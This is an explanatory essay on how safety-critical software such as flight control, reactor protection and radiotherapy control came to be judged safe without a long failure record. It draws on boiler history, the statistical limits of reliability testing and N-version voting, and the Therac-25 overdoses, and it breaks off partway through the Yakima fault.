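# How safety-critical software became an engineering practice without a long record of failures

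## Why software was called too young for safety judgment

Safety-critical software can kill or injure people if it malfunctions, alone or together with other faults. It moves the control surfaces of airliners, sets the dose in radiotherapy machines and shuts down nuclear reactors. Software took over these jobs mostly between the 1970s and the 1990s, while some leading computer scientists were writing that their field could not yet produce reliable programs. An inspector who had to approve such a system could not look up how similar ones had failed, as a boiler inspector can, so engineers had to find other grounds for calling a system safe. People who want to use machine learning in cars and hospitals now face much the same difficulty, which is one reason to study what the earlier engineers did and how well it worked.

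A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to an accident, such as a high-power beam switched on in a radiotherapy machine with nothing in place to spread it. A requirement is a statement of what the software must do, for example that the barrier at a railway crossing must come down twenty seconds before the train arrives. A program can meet that requirement every time and people will still die if a loaded lorry needs thirty seconds to clear the tracks. A design fault is a mistake built into the system from the start, which causes failure whenever the triggering conditions occur. A calendar routine that treats every fourth year as a leap year will run correctly for decades and then fail in 2100, in every copy on the same day.

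Reliability, which is how consistently a system does what its requirements state, is easy to mistake for safety, which is freedom from accidents. A gas heater that cuts out at every draught is unreliable but safe, while the crossing barrier is reliable but dangerous. The difference matters for software because nearly all accidents involving it have come from wrong requirements, not coding errors, according to Nancy Leveson's *The Therac-25* (2017). Leveson, an engineer at MIT, had by then spent thirty years investigating such accidents or reading the reports on them, but her claim is an expert judgment, not a published count.

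### What engineers mean by experience

When an engineer approves a bridge on the strength of experience, that experience includes both the long service of other bridges of the same type and the collapses that showed how the type fails. Engineers also allow a margin. For example, if the calculated bursting pressure of a boiler is 400 pounds per square inch and the owner may run it at 100, the factor of four covers bad iron, corrosion and mistakes in the calculation. The profession writes these lessons and margins down in codes, which it revises after accidents.

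Leveson's 1992 paper "High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software" compares software to boilers (reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021). James Watt's engines ran on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch, and he opposed higher pressures as too dangerous. Soon after his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England built high-pressure engines. Steamboat owners adopted them, and the boilers began to explode. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 had killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097.

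Engineers first tried safety valves and lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising. Nobody properly understood how steam pressure built up inside a boiler until well after the middle of the century. Designers had also assumed that operators would be careful, but the operators had little training and could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices. A six-year study by the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, with apparatus paid for by the US government's first research grant in technology, disproved false theories of why boilers burst and produced guidelines for building them.

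Congress passed a law on steamboat boilers in 1852, and steamboat accidents fell. Locomotives and factory boilers, which the law did not cover, kept exploding. Britain enforced high standards later in the century, and in 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people there and 383 in the United States. The United States had about twice Britain's population, so population does not explain the gap, though a fair comparison would also need the number of boilers in each country. The United States got uniform codes only after that, through the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

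Engineers need more than a record of failures to learn what is safe. Boilers had been bursting for decades before anyone could say with much confidence what made one safe. People had to collect the cases, run experiments, and turn the findings into rules that an inspector could enforce. The engineer Edward Bindon Marten collected cases in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* in 1872, for the company that inspected and insured boilers in the English Midlands. Leveson's steam-engine paper describes the same progression from accident to correction to code in engineering generally, and adds that it is a very slow way to accumulate knowledge.

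That route also depends on designs that repeat. The historian of engineering Walter Vincenti distinguished between normal and radical design. In normal design, the engineer knows from the outset how the device works and what its usual features are, and has good reason to expect success. Before the jet, for example, someone designing an aircraft engine assumed it would be a four-stroke petrol piston engine, and worked on its weight, fuel consumption and power. In radical design, the engineer may not know how to arrange the device or even how it will work, and has "no presumption of success".

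Normal design takes a long time to develop. Michael Jackson's *Engineering and Software Engineering*, a paper from about 2010 that applies Vincenti's distinction to programming, gives examples. Two researchers spent 1915 to 1926 on wind-tunnel tests and analysis of 150 propeller designs. Aircraft makers took about twenty years to learn how to rivet a metal skin with the rivet heads flush. Karl Benz patented his car in 1886, but cars had no normal design until the 1920s.

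### Why software fitted this badly

Almost any program that controlled a dangerous machine in the 1970s or 1980s was a radical design in Vincenti's sense. This novelty was temporary, but software also differed from boilers in ways unrelated to its age.

Software does not wear out. Its faults are there at the beginning and stay throughout the life of the system, as Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA, write in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The absence of wear makes failures harder to guard against. Ten bearings from the same factory wear out at different times, often with some noise beforehand, and a spare will usually still be good when the first one goes. Ten copies of a program contain the same design fault, so an input that triggers it makes them all fail together, including the spare.

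Software is also very easy to change. Blum (1988), in the technical journal of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, pointed out that production hardware is expensive to modify, so manufacturers have a strong motive to prove the design before production starts. A programmer can change a program's text in a minute and copy it for almost nothing, but checking that the change did no harm takes as much work as ever.

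The deepest difference between software and the products of older engineering fields is mathematical. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft, explained it in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He wrote that most of what engineers in older fields build can be described by continuous functions, which means that a small change in input produces a correspondingly small change in output. If an engineer measures how far a steel beam sags under ten tonnes and under twenty, the sag at fifteen will lie between the two measurements. Two tests therefore cover every load in the range. Safety margins depend on the same property, so a beam that holds twenty tonnes can be trusted with five.

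A program can work correctly on either side of a point and still fail at that point. Suppose that a flight computer must change its behaviour at 10,000 metres and above, but the programmer has typed "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to". The computer acts correctly at 9,999 metres and at 10,001, but wrongly at 10,000, so tests at the two neighbouring heights would miss the fault. The fault is a single character, and the programmer cannot guard against it with a safety margin, as an engineer can by making a beam four times stronger than it needs to be.

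One could try to test everything instead. Parnas noted that engineers did exactly this with the switching systems that came before computers, because those had few possible states. Computer circuits have a great many states, but manufacturers build them from small units repeated over and over, and can test each kind of unit exhaustively. Software has neither escape. A program that stores just ten ordinary 32-bit numbers has 2 to the power 320 possible states, roughly a 1 followed by 96 zeros, and its parts do not repeat. (How far testing can go in practice is a separate calculation, and a discouraging one.)

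Continuous mathematics protects an engineer only from surprises in the effects that the calculation includes. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge could be described by continuous mathematics, but in 1940 a wind of about 40 miles an hour shook it to pieces because its designer had given too little thought to what wind does to a shallow, narrow roadway. Older engineering did have a way to apply what was learned from one such surprise to every later design, and every designer of suspension bridges learned from Tacoma Narrows. By contrast, when programmers discover a mistyped comparison, they correct one line in one program, and perhaps some of them remember to check their boundary values.

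### The charge of immaturity

Programmers themselves said that their field was immature. In 1968 the NATO Science Committee sponsored a conference in Germany called "Software Engineering", a phrase the organisers had "deliberately chosen as being provocative". They meant that people who made software needed, and lacked, the kind of theory and practical discipline that the established branches of engineering already had. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra told the meeting he found it refreshing that responsible people admitted the failure of software, since "the admission of shortcomings is the primary condition for improvement". Jackson, who quotes both remarks, complains that the participants then hardly looked at the engineering they had come to imitate. Doug McIlroy proposed catalogues of standard software components, modelled on an engineer's parts list, but the idea was not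 taken up outside his own session.

Mary Shaw, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, later described the phrase as "a statement of aspiration" in *Prospects for an Engineering Discipline of Software* (2002).

President Reagan had called for a defence that would destroy nuclear missiles in flight, and the Pentagon had set up an organisation to build it. On 28 June 1985, Parnas resigned from that organisation's computing panel and submitted eight essays with his letter. In the first, he explained why software is unreliable in general. He wrote that buyers can reasonably expect most engineered products to work once their makers have finished testing them, but that software normally reaches its users with major bugs, and "the most competent programmers in the world cannot avoid such problems". He added that most programmers could not use even the few mathematical tools that existed.

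The second essay argued more narrowly that nobody had ever put a large software system into use without extensive testing under realistic conditions, and that nobody could rehearse a nuclear attack. Parnas wrote that military software became dependable because it failed in the field and someone was there to fix it. The Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile defence would have had to work the first time, in a single battle of thirty to ninety minutes.

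The argument about rehearsal counts against missile defence but not against most other safety-critical software, since an aircraft can be test-flown and a radiotherapy machine can fire its beam into a tank of water. The argument about discontinuity applies to all safety-critical software, and Parnas called the difference a fundamental one that better technology would not remove.

Shaw (1990) was more hopeful, arguing in *Prospects for an engineering discipline of software* that software engineering was "not yet a true engineering discipline" but could become one. She had studied how older fields made the change, and a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reproduces her scheme. A field starts as craft, practiced by virtuosos and amateurs who work by intuition and brute force and pass on what they know casually, if at all. Then commerce takes it up,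 and skilled craftsmen follow established procedures. Professional engineering comes last, when people with a formal education design by analysis and theory. In her later lecture slides, *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*, Shaw said the practical benefit of reaching this stage is that ordinary people can do what used to take a virtuoso. The Academies' report found that programmers treated most software designs as innovative even where existing knowledge should have made them routine.

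If software was simply different, as Parnas argued, waiting would not have helped much. If it was young, as Shaw argued, it needed what boilers and propellers had needed, which was decades of people building the same kind of thing and keeping notes. Some evidence supports Shaw. The first programs for analysing the grammar of programming languages, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, were clever one-off inventions, but after theorists worked out formal grammars, a standard tool could generate such programs automatically. Jackson counts compilers, file systems and databases among the areas with established specialists. But he observes that none of these deals closely with the physical world, and even in 2010 he was not sure that software for radiotherapy or power stations had developed nearly as far. When investigators wrote up the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, they had standard names for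 its turntable and other mechanical parts but had to use whatever names the programmer had typed for the pieces of its software.

### Software takes over anyway

Engineers put computers in safety-critical systems anyway. In 1972 NASA flew an F-8 fighter with a digital computer in place of the mechanical linkage between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces, and in 1988 the Airbus A320 brought digital flight control into airline service. The software of the Therac-25 dates from 1974, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machine gave six people massive overdoses of radiation. Nuclear plants adopted computers later. When Leveson wrote about steam engines in 1992, Ontario Hydro had recently obtained a licence for Canada's first fully computerised reactor shutdown system, which had about 6,000 lines of code. The British authorities were evaluating a system for the Sizewell B reactor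 with 100,000 lines and between 300 and 400 microprocessors. Leveson thought the Canadian program was simple enough to analyse thoroughly, but the British one was well beyond the available methods.

Butler and Finelli recount that computers at first mostly did what analogue equipment had done before them. An engineer who replaced an old controller therefore at least knew from long use what the new one should do. Cheap computing power then led designers to add functions that no earlier equipment had performed. Over the same years, according to Leveson, engineers were losing the distrust that had made them keep hardware backups. They began to remove interlocks, the devices that physically prevent a dangerous action unless set conditions are met, because these cost money or, in aircraft, added weight.

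By then, software had failed many times, both in offices and in military systems. Borning (1987) described several occasions on which the North American air defence command's early-warning system falsely reported incoming Soviet missiles. But the field lacked a body of fatal accidents investigated and published in enough detail for others to learn from.

Leveson thought there had been few deaths because engineers had so far let computers into few of the places where a mistake could kill, not because the software was good. She expected the risk to grow as they let computers into more of them. Backups must also have hidden some of the evidence. The flaws that killed patients on the Therac-25 had been harmless in an earlier machine, the Therac-20, because of its hardware design, so the same software could be wrong for years without anyone being hurt or learning from the errors. A low number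 of deaths is weak evidence of safety when software has had little use where mistakes could kill and other equipment has been catching its errors.

Nobody could want a record of failures like the boilermakers', which included more than 2,500 deaths on American steamboats alone. Leveson pointed out that even a few accidents with an airliner or a reactor may be a disaster. Yet the authorities did license the reactors and certify the aircraft, so they had to base those decisions on something other than past failures.

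## Why testing and duplicate programs could not replace experience

Neither laboratory testing nor duplicate programs can show that an airliner's flight-control software is safe enough. Engineers without an accident record could try to estimate the software's failure rate by running it in a laboratory. Software engineers also adapted the hardware practice of fitting spares, by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority output. The reasons these methods fall short are mostly arithmetical, starting with how rare failures must be.

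### One in a billion

In aviation, a failure condition is the effect of a failed or wrong function on the aircraft and the people in it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts failure conditions into five classes, and the worse the class, the rarer it has to be. These are the current limits, as average probabilities per hour of flight, from FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024):

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | What the limit means |
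|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | May happen to every aircraft of the type |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | Several times among a number of aircraft |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million | A few times in the life of the whole type |
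| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | Not expected in the life of the whole type |

The FAA calls these numbers aids to engineering judgment and does not accept a calculation alone. If experience shows that a catastrophic condition can occur, a manufacturer cannot dismiss it by calculating a probability below one in a billion. The rules also forbid designs in which a single failure leads to catastrophe. Still, software that moves an airliner's control surfaces belongs in the bottom row of the table, so its makers had to ask whether they could show that its probability of failure was anywhere near one in a billion.

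In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, the computer scientist John Rushby (2011) explains the limit of one in a billion per hour with an imaginary fleet of 100 aircraft. Each flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a fleet total of about ten million hours. Each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, or 100 per aircraft. For none of the 100 to be likely in ten million hours, each can have a probability of at most about one in a billion per hour. But if all 100 conditions were exactly at that limit, the fleet would suffer one catastrophe on average, and the chance of at least one would be 63 percent. Rushby also points out that manufacturers now build some types in the thousands and that airlines fly them more intensively and for longer, but the limit has not changed.

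The FAA gives a different history of the number, which goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British authorities put the risk of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents. All the systems together could therefore cause one severe accident per ten million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard to check this proved impractical, so the authorities assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the risk. The European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, uses the same accident rate and the same one-tenth share. *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the trade magazine Vertical, starts from roughly four accidents per million hours in the 1970s, which would make the target an improvement on the existing record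 rather than a continuation of it. This difference matters little because the number of failure conditions was a rough guess.

So the target itself came from experience with aircraft that had little or no software. The FAA adopted it in 1982 and has kept the values since.

### How long a test would have to run

A program can have a failure rate even though it has no parts to wear out. Butler and Finelli explain that a program is either right or wrong for each input, but the outside world supplies the inputs in an unpredictable order. Suppose a fault shows itself only when the aircraft is banking, one sensor has dropped out and the pilot moves a particular switch. The program will fail every time those conditions occur together, which will happen at some average rate.

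If a program fails at a constant rate of r failures per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−rT). This chance falls to 5 percent when rT is about 3. An engineer who has watched a program run for 3/r hours without failure can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below r. The confidence level means that a program with a failure rate of r or higher would pass this test at most one time in twenty. For 99 percent confidence, the test must last 4.6/r hours, as Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) show in their tables for industrial assessors in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*.

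For a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, 3/r is three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. If the program fails once during testing and nobody changes it, the required testing time rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

Rushby's hypothetical fleet would log ten million hours over its service life, one three-hundredth of the hours the formula requires. Even with no software failures, that record would support only a claim that the failure rate was below about three in ten million per hour. The fleet's whole service life could not confirm that the software met the authorities' target, so a shorter test before passenger service could not either.

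Butler and Finelli set the requirement at one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, ten times stricter than one in a billion hours, and calculated how long a laboratory would wait on average to see a single failure. The wait would be 1.14 million years with one copy of the system on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies, each receiving its own inputs. They note that such equipment is so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies, and with ten the wait would be 114,000 years. Because one failure would be little evidence, a proper test would take even longer.

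Testers can sometimes save time by running a program faster than it runs in use, but they can't speed up flight control software much, because the computer already takes in new readings ten or more times a second and designers tend to use all the computing power they have. Checking whether each output is correct also often takes longer than producing it.

### Extrapolating from repairs

Programmers also repair a program when it fails, and the record of repairs provides information that a plain test doesn't use. Since the early 1970s, statisticians have tried to use this information in reliability growth models. The analyst notes how long the program ran before each failure, fits a curve to the improvement, and uses the curve to estimate the failure rate after the latest repair without a long test of the repaired program.

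Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In program A1, the chance of failing on a given input was 0.98 at the first bug and 0.0008 at the sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value.

That is fast progress, but to meet the requirement for a ten-hour flight, a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second must fail on no more than about three inputs in a million billion. According to the curve, A1 would meet that requirement after 23 repairs. But programmers cannot repair a bug until they have found it, and the 23rd would cause a failure only about once in a hundred million million inputs. At ten inputs a second, finding it would take about 340,000 years. The other five programs would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years for the last bug alone. These estimates generously assume that a curve fitted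 to six bugs still holds for the next seventeen.

The statistician Bev Littlewood saw the same slowdown in real projects. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives figures for a command and control system. After 40 failures and about 6,400 seconds of running, its estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds. By the 130th failure, the system had run for nearly twelve times as long, but the estimate had not quite quadrupled. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less.

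A study that E. N. Adams published in 1984, using problem reports from large IBM systems, shows how rare the later faults can be. About a third of the faults would each appear once in 5,000 years of running. A programmer in an office could ignore such a fault. But 5,000 years is about 44 million hours, so if the fault were in an aircraft and its effect were catastrophic, it would be more than twenty times too frequent for the FAA's limit.

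Littlewood's strongest objection to reliability growth models is that the last repair may have introduced a new fault, and the earlier failure history puts no limit on how serious that fault could be. The cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the hours since the repair. Showing with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below r then again takes about 3/r hours of operation without failure.

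### Starting from ignorance

In 1993 Littlewood and his colleague Lorenzo Strigini argued that an engineer who starts with almost no idea how reliable a program is, and then sees it run for t hours without failing, can claim only an even chance that it will run for another t hours without failing.

The argument is Bayesian, which means it starts with a range of beliefs about the failure rate and adjusts them to the evidence. In the simplest version, the engineer begins by treating every rate r as equally plausible. A program with rate r runs for t hours without failing with probability e^(−rt), so after a failure-free test the engineer weights each rate by that probability, and high rates count for very little. Averaged over all the rates with these weights, the chance of surviving a further s hours is t/(t + s), which is one half when s equals t. For the chance of failure in the next hour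 to be one in a billion, t has to be about a billion hours, so the Bayesian calculation still requires an impractically long test.

Engineers are seldom so ignorant. They know who wrote the program, how carefully, and how complicated it is, so they may reasonably start with a good opinion of it. But a year of testing is fewer than 9,000 hours, which could hardly change that opinion enough to justify believing in a failure rate of one in a billion per hour. An engineer who believes in that rate after the test must have believed in something close to it beforehand. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the initial opinion was sound. A later proposal addresses this by putting a number on the belief that a program will never fail dangerously.

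### Several programs and a vote

Hardware engineers had reached very low failure rates without having to run tests for thousands of years. They installed several moderately reliable units and multiplied the units' probabilities of failure. If two computers each have a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in ten billion. Engineers can make this independence believable by giving the computers separate boxes and power supplies and putting shielding between them.

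Running copies of one program does not protect against design faults, because every copy has the same ones. In N-version programming, separate teams write different programs from the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs and selects the majority result. If the teams make unrelated mistakes, the majority result will nearly always be correct.

Butler and Finelli show how much independent failures would improve reliability. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, the vote goes wrong only when at least two of them fail on the same input. If the failures are independent, any given pair fails together on one input in a trillion, and there are three pairs. At one input a second, the system fails about once in a hundred million hours, which meets the standard for ultra-reliability, a failure rate below about one in ten million per hour. A laboratory could check the figure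 for each version, because running three million inputs without failure takes only 35 days.

The estimated failure rate for three versions of a program depends on the assumption that they fail independently. Without that assumption, the combined rate could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred per hour, depending on how often the versions' mistakes coincide. The assumption can therefore change the estimate by a factor of a million, and it rests on a guess about how people make mistakes.

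In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The average version was fairly good, failing on about 700 of them. If the versions had failed independently at that average rate, two or more would have failed together on at most about 170 inputs. They failed together on many more, and Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99 percent confidence level. Experiments by other researchers gave the same result.

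Littlewood gives two reasons why separate teams' programs fail together. The obvious one is that people tend to make similar mistakes. The other is that some inputs are harder to handle than others, which is enough to make failures correlated even if the teams have nothing in common. For example, if 99 percent of inputs are so easy that no version ever fails on them, and each version has a 1 percent chance of failing on any of the rest, then each version fails on one input in 10,000 overall. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a hundred million. But both will fail on one in 10,000 of the hard inputs, which is one in a million of all inputs, or a hundred times more often. In general, the chance that two such versions fail together is the square of the average failure probability plus the variance of that probability from input to input, so it equals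 the square alone only if every input is equally hard.

Some researchers disputed the credibility of these experiments. Without going into the details, Butler and Finelli pointed to a limitation that no better experiment could remove. Experimenters must observe coincident failures to study them, so they have to use programs that fail fairly often. Knight and Leveson's average version failed about once in 1,400 inputs. The mistakes that survive in far better programs may be less alike, or they may be more alike because only the really hard cases are left. The experiment cannot show which, and this weakens it as evidence against voting in aircraft. But because of its results, anyone who wants to multiply the failure probabilities must justify assuming that the failures are independent, and they have no experiment to cite either.

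Suppose, for example, that each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, any two versions will fail together about once in ten billion hours, which is well within the limit. Now suppose that they actually fail together once in ten million hours. A laboratory could run the system for 100 years and would most likely see no joint failure. That result would seem to confirm independence, even though the joint failure rate was a thousand times higher than it would be if failures were independent. Butler and Finelli wrote that "negative results are possible, but never positive results," meaning that such a test could disprove independence but not establish it.

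They also considered whether a more complex model could allow for some dependence between the programs' failures. Such a model would need a rule for predicting how often programs fail together from things a laboratory can measure in reasonable time. The rule can't be derived from laws of nature, because the errors come from human reasoning. To establish it by experiment, researchers would need many sets of programs and more than 100,000 years of testing for each set.

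In the experiments, several versions voting together were consistently more reliable than one, so an engineer may still have good reason to pay for them. But the engineer cannot say how much more reliable they are, or certify a failure probability of one in a billion because each of three programs has a failure probability of one in a million.

### Where testing can work

Testing can more easily show that a system is reliable enough if the system rarely has to act. A nuclear reactor's protection system is idle most of the time, so its requirement is stated as the probability that it fails when needed. Littlewood calculates that 4,600 demands without a failure give 99 percent confidence that the system fails no more than once per 1,000 demands, and that showing one in 10,000 takes 46,000. These figures are modest compared with aviation's, but if the reactor needs protection only once a year,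 a system that fails one time in 1,000 will fail about once in nine million hours.

Butler and Finelli calculated how quickly testing time falls as inputs become rarer, keeping their own strict requirement and allowing a tenth of a second for each test. Testing would take 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, 1,900 years at one a minute, 32 years at one an hour, and 16 days at one a month. They thought these figures optimistic because a system with more time between inputs usually takes longer to process each one, which slows testing.

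The software for the Sizewell B reactor was the large British program that Leveson had thought too complex for the methods of the day. Engineers tested it on 46,000 demands, but only after the authorities had licensed the system. Before that, the experts had to judge the software by how it had been written, by an unusually thorough analysis of the code, parts of which were too complex to analyse, and by many tests that did not reflect the mix of demands the reactor would produce. They agreed that the evidence did not support the original requirement of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, but did support one in 1,000. A safety reassessment of the plant, which also had a simpler hard-wired backup system, found that one in 1,000 was enough.

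A program's failure rate depends on the mix of demands placed on it. Littlewood points out that the same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another because the two sites use it differently. Test results can be used in the formula only if situations come up in testing about as often as they will in real operation.

The same difficulty arises when engineers want to count hours that a program has already run for someone else. Makers of industrial equipment often ask safety assessors to accept such a record. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical case. The client wants to use an existing operating system and has logs of about a hundred million hours in which the relevant function never failed. By the formula, thirty million such hours would be enough to support the client's claim of less than one failure in ten million hours.

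Ladkin and Littlewood do not accept the claim. The formula applies to repeated trials, like coin tosses, in which earlier results do not affect later ones. An operating system's behaviour can depend on anything that has happened since it started up, so its whole run from start-up to shutdown is a single trial. The input to that trial is everything the system received during the run and when it received it, and that exact sequence will almost certainly never occur again. A hundred million hours of operation may therefore contain rather few trials, and none of them need resemble how the next customer will use the system.

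A record of past use counts only if the program either ignores everything but its present input or returns to the same starting state between uses. Its chance of failure must also stay constant. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the new use must present identical inputs in identical proportions, not just similar ones. They give the example of a program that enters a maintenance mode, and stops doing its normal job, when it receives an unusual combination of inputs. The original users never enter that combination, so their logs show no failures. A new customer whose equipment occasionally produces it will see the program fail, even though the inputs otherwise match the old ones.

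The logs must also contain every failure, including any that other equipment masked. The Therac-20's years of use would not have met this condition, because the hardware hid the software's errors. Assessors must also have thought of every outside influence on the program. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's cases, a developer assured the assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals at all. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

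Some software can meet these conditions. If a protection function starts afresh each time, reacts to a short burst of readings and then resets, each demand on it is nearly an independent trial, so a careful log of past demands is real evidence of its reliability. Flight control fits the conditions much less well because it runs continuously. Even with a perfect record, it would need more hours than any fleet will fly to provide enough evidence.

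Butler and Finelli saw two options and disliked both. Society could accept failure rates high enough to measure, or it could stop expecting anyone to measure them. At Sizewell, the authorities found that they could accept a failure rate that testing could measure. Aviation authorities kept the figure of one in a billion for the aircraft's failure conditions but set no such figure for software errors, because the drafters of the 1992 guidelines, DO-178B, did not trust any of the estimation methods they had examined.

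## What the Therac-25 accidents taught

The six known overdoses from the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave software engineers their first record of fatal failures detailed enough for outsiders to study. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993). Much of its evidence came from lawsuits, so it must have helped that Clark Turner, then Nancy Leveson's doctoral student, was also a qualified attorney.

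Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company that mainly built nuclear reactors, made the Therac-25. It had installed eleven of the machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. Four of the eleven gave the six overdoses.

### A machine with two beams

A medical accelerator speeds up electrons to treat tumours. The electrons can reach shallow tissue directly. To treat deeper tissue, the machine fires them at a target that gives off X-rays. The Therac-25 could do both, so a hospital needed only one machine.

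The narrow beam that leaves the accelerator is dangerous to living tissue. In electron mode, magnets sweep the beam to spread it out. In X-ray mode, a cone-shaped filter evens out the rays, but it absorbs so much of them that the electron current has to be about 100 times higher than in electron mode. The Therac-25's magnets, target and filter sat on a turntable that moved the right equipment into the beam's path. In a third position, a mirror and a light showed the operator where the beam would strike, and no beam was supposed to come on. If the machine produces the X-ray current with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient gets an enormous dose. All accelerators with two modes have this hazard.

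AECL and a French company, CGR, had earlier built the Therac-6, which produced only X-rays, and the Therac-20, which could produce X-rays or electrons. Each was an older CGR accelerator with a minicomputer added for convenience. The accelerators could run without the computer and kept their own safety devices. On the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the beam as it swept, and mechanical interlocks guarded against other hazards. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the outset and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware. Its turntable had three small switches that signalled its position to the computer, and the software controlled whether the beam could come on.

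One person wrote the Therac-25's software over several years. Leveson dates it to 1974 in her 2017 article, but according to the earlier paper, work on the Therac-6 program began in 1972, AECL carried parts of that program over to the Therac-25 around 1976, and its engineers also borrowed routines from the Therac-20. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the borrowed routines until a bug turned up in both machines. When lawyers later questioned AECL employees, none could say anything about the programmer's education or experience.

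### The six overdoses

A single treatment usually delivers about 200 rads, and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of those exposed. The doses in this table are estimates, because clinics that re-created the faults got very different results on different machines.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
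| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would have needed a new hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but much lower than in 1987 | Skin grafts, minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Died of the overdose after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Already terminally ill; died in April of complications from the overdose |

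### The fault at Tyler

Operators entered each prescription at a terminal outside the treatment room. Before AECL installed the first machine, they had complained that this took too long, so the company let them press the return key to copy values already set at the machine. If the program detected a problem, it could suspend the treatment, which required a full reset, or pause it. After a pause, the operator could press P to proceed, up to five times. Pauses were routine, and on some days one clinic had an average of 40 malfunctions that staff attributed to underdoses. An operator testified that her instructors had told her of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

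On 21 March 1986, the operator was preparing to give a man electron treatment on his back. She typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, moved the cursor up, changed the "x" to "e", and pressed return until she reached the bottom of the screen. The screen showed that the beam was ready, and she turned it on. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet attached to the machine described this only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose had been either too high or too low. *Medical Devices*, a later version of the account in a book by Leveson, adds that AECL had expected these messages to appear only during its own development work.

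The display showed that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested, so she pressed P to continue the treatment. The reading was low because the radiation had been too intense for the instruments that measured the dose. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up when the second burst hit his arm. The video monitor was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken, so the operator didn't know anything was wrong until he pounded on the door.

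Three weeks later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. This time Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, took the machine out of service and worked with her to reproduce the fault. They found that the fault depended on how fast she edited the prescription. Hager had to practice before he could type fast enough to trigger it at will, and AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until he told them to type faster.

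The program ran several tasks at once, and they shared data. When the operator chose a mode and an energy, the keyboard task stored them as a two-part code. One task read the first part and moved the turntable to match. The data-entry task read the second part, looked up the beam settings, and then took about eight seconds to set a group of magnets that bend the beam.

The programmer had foreseen that an operator might change the prescription during those eight seconds. A delay routine ran once for each magnet and checked for changes, but only while a certain flag was set, and it cleared that flag at the end of its first run. The data-entry task therefore missed any change made after the first magnet's delay.

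The second mistake was in how the data-entry task checked, once the magnets were ready, whether the operator had finished typing. It used a variable that showed only that the cursor had reached the bottom line at some point, not that it was still there. At Tyler, the operator had reached the bottom line, gone back up to correct the mode, and returned, all within eight seconds. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept the X-ray settings, and the program did not check that the two matched.

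This kind of fault is called a race condition, because the result depends on which of several simultaneous tasks reaches the shared data first. Testing could easily miss it. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years without a serious accident, and a tester who typed slowly would never have triggered the fault.

### The fault at Yakima

The overdose at Yakima in January 1987 had a different cause. The operator had moved the turntable to the mirror position to check where the beam would fall. He then pressed a "set" button or typed the equivalent command, which should have brought the X-ray equipment into place.

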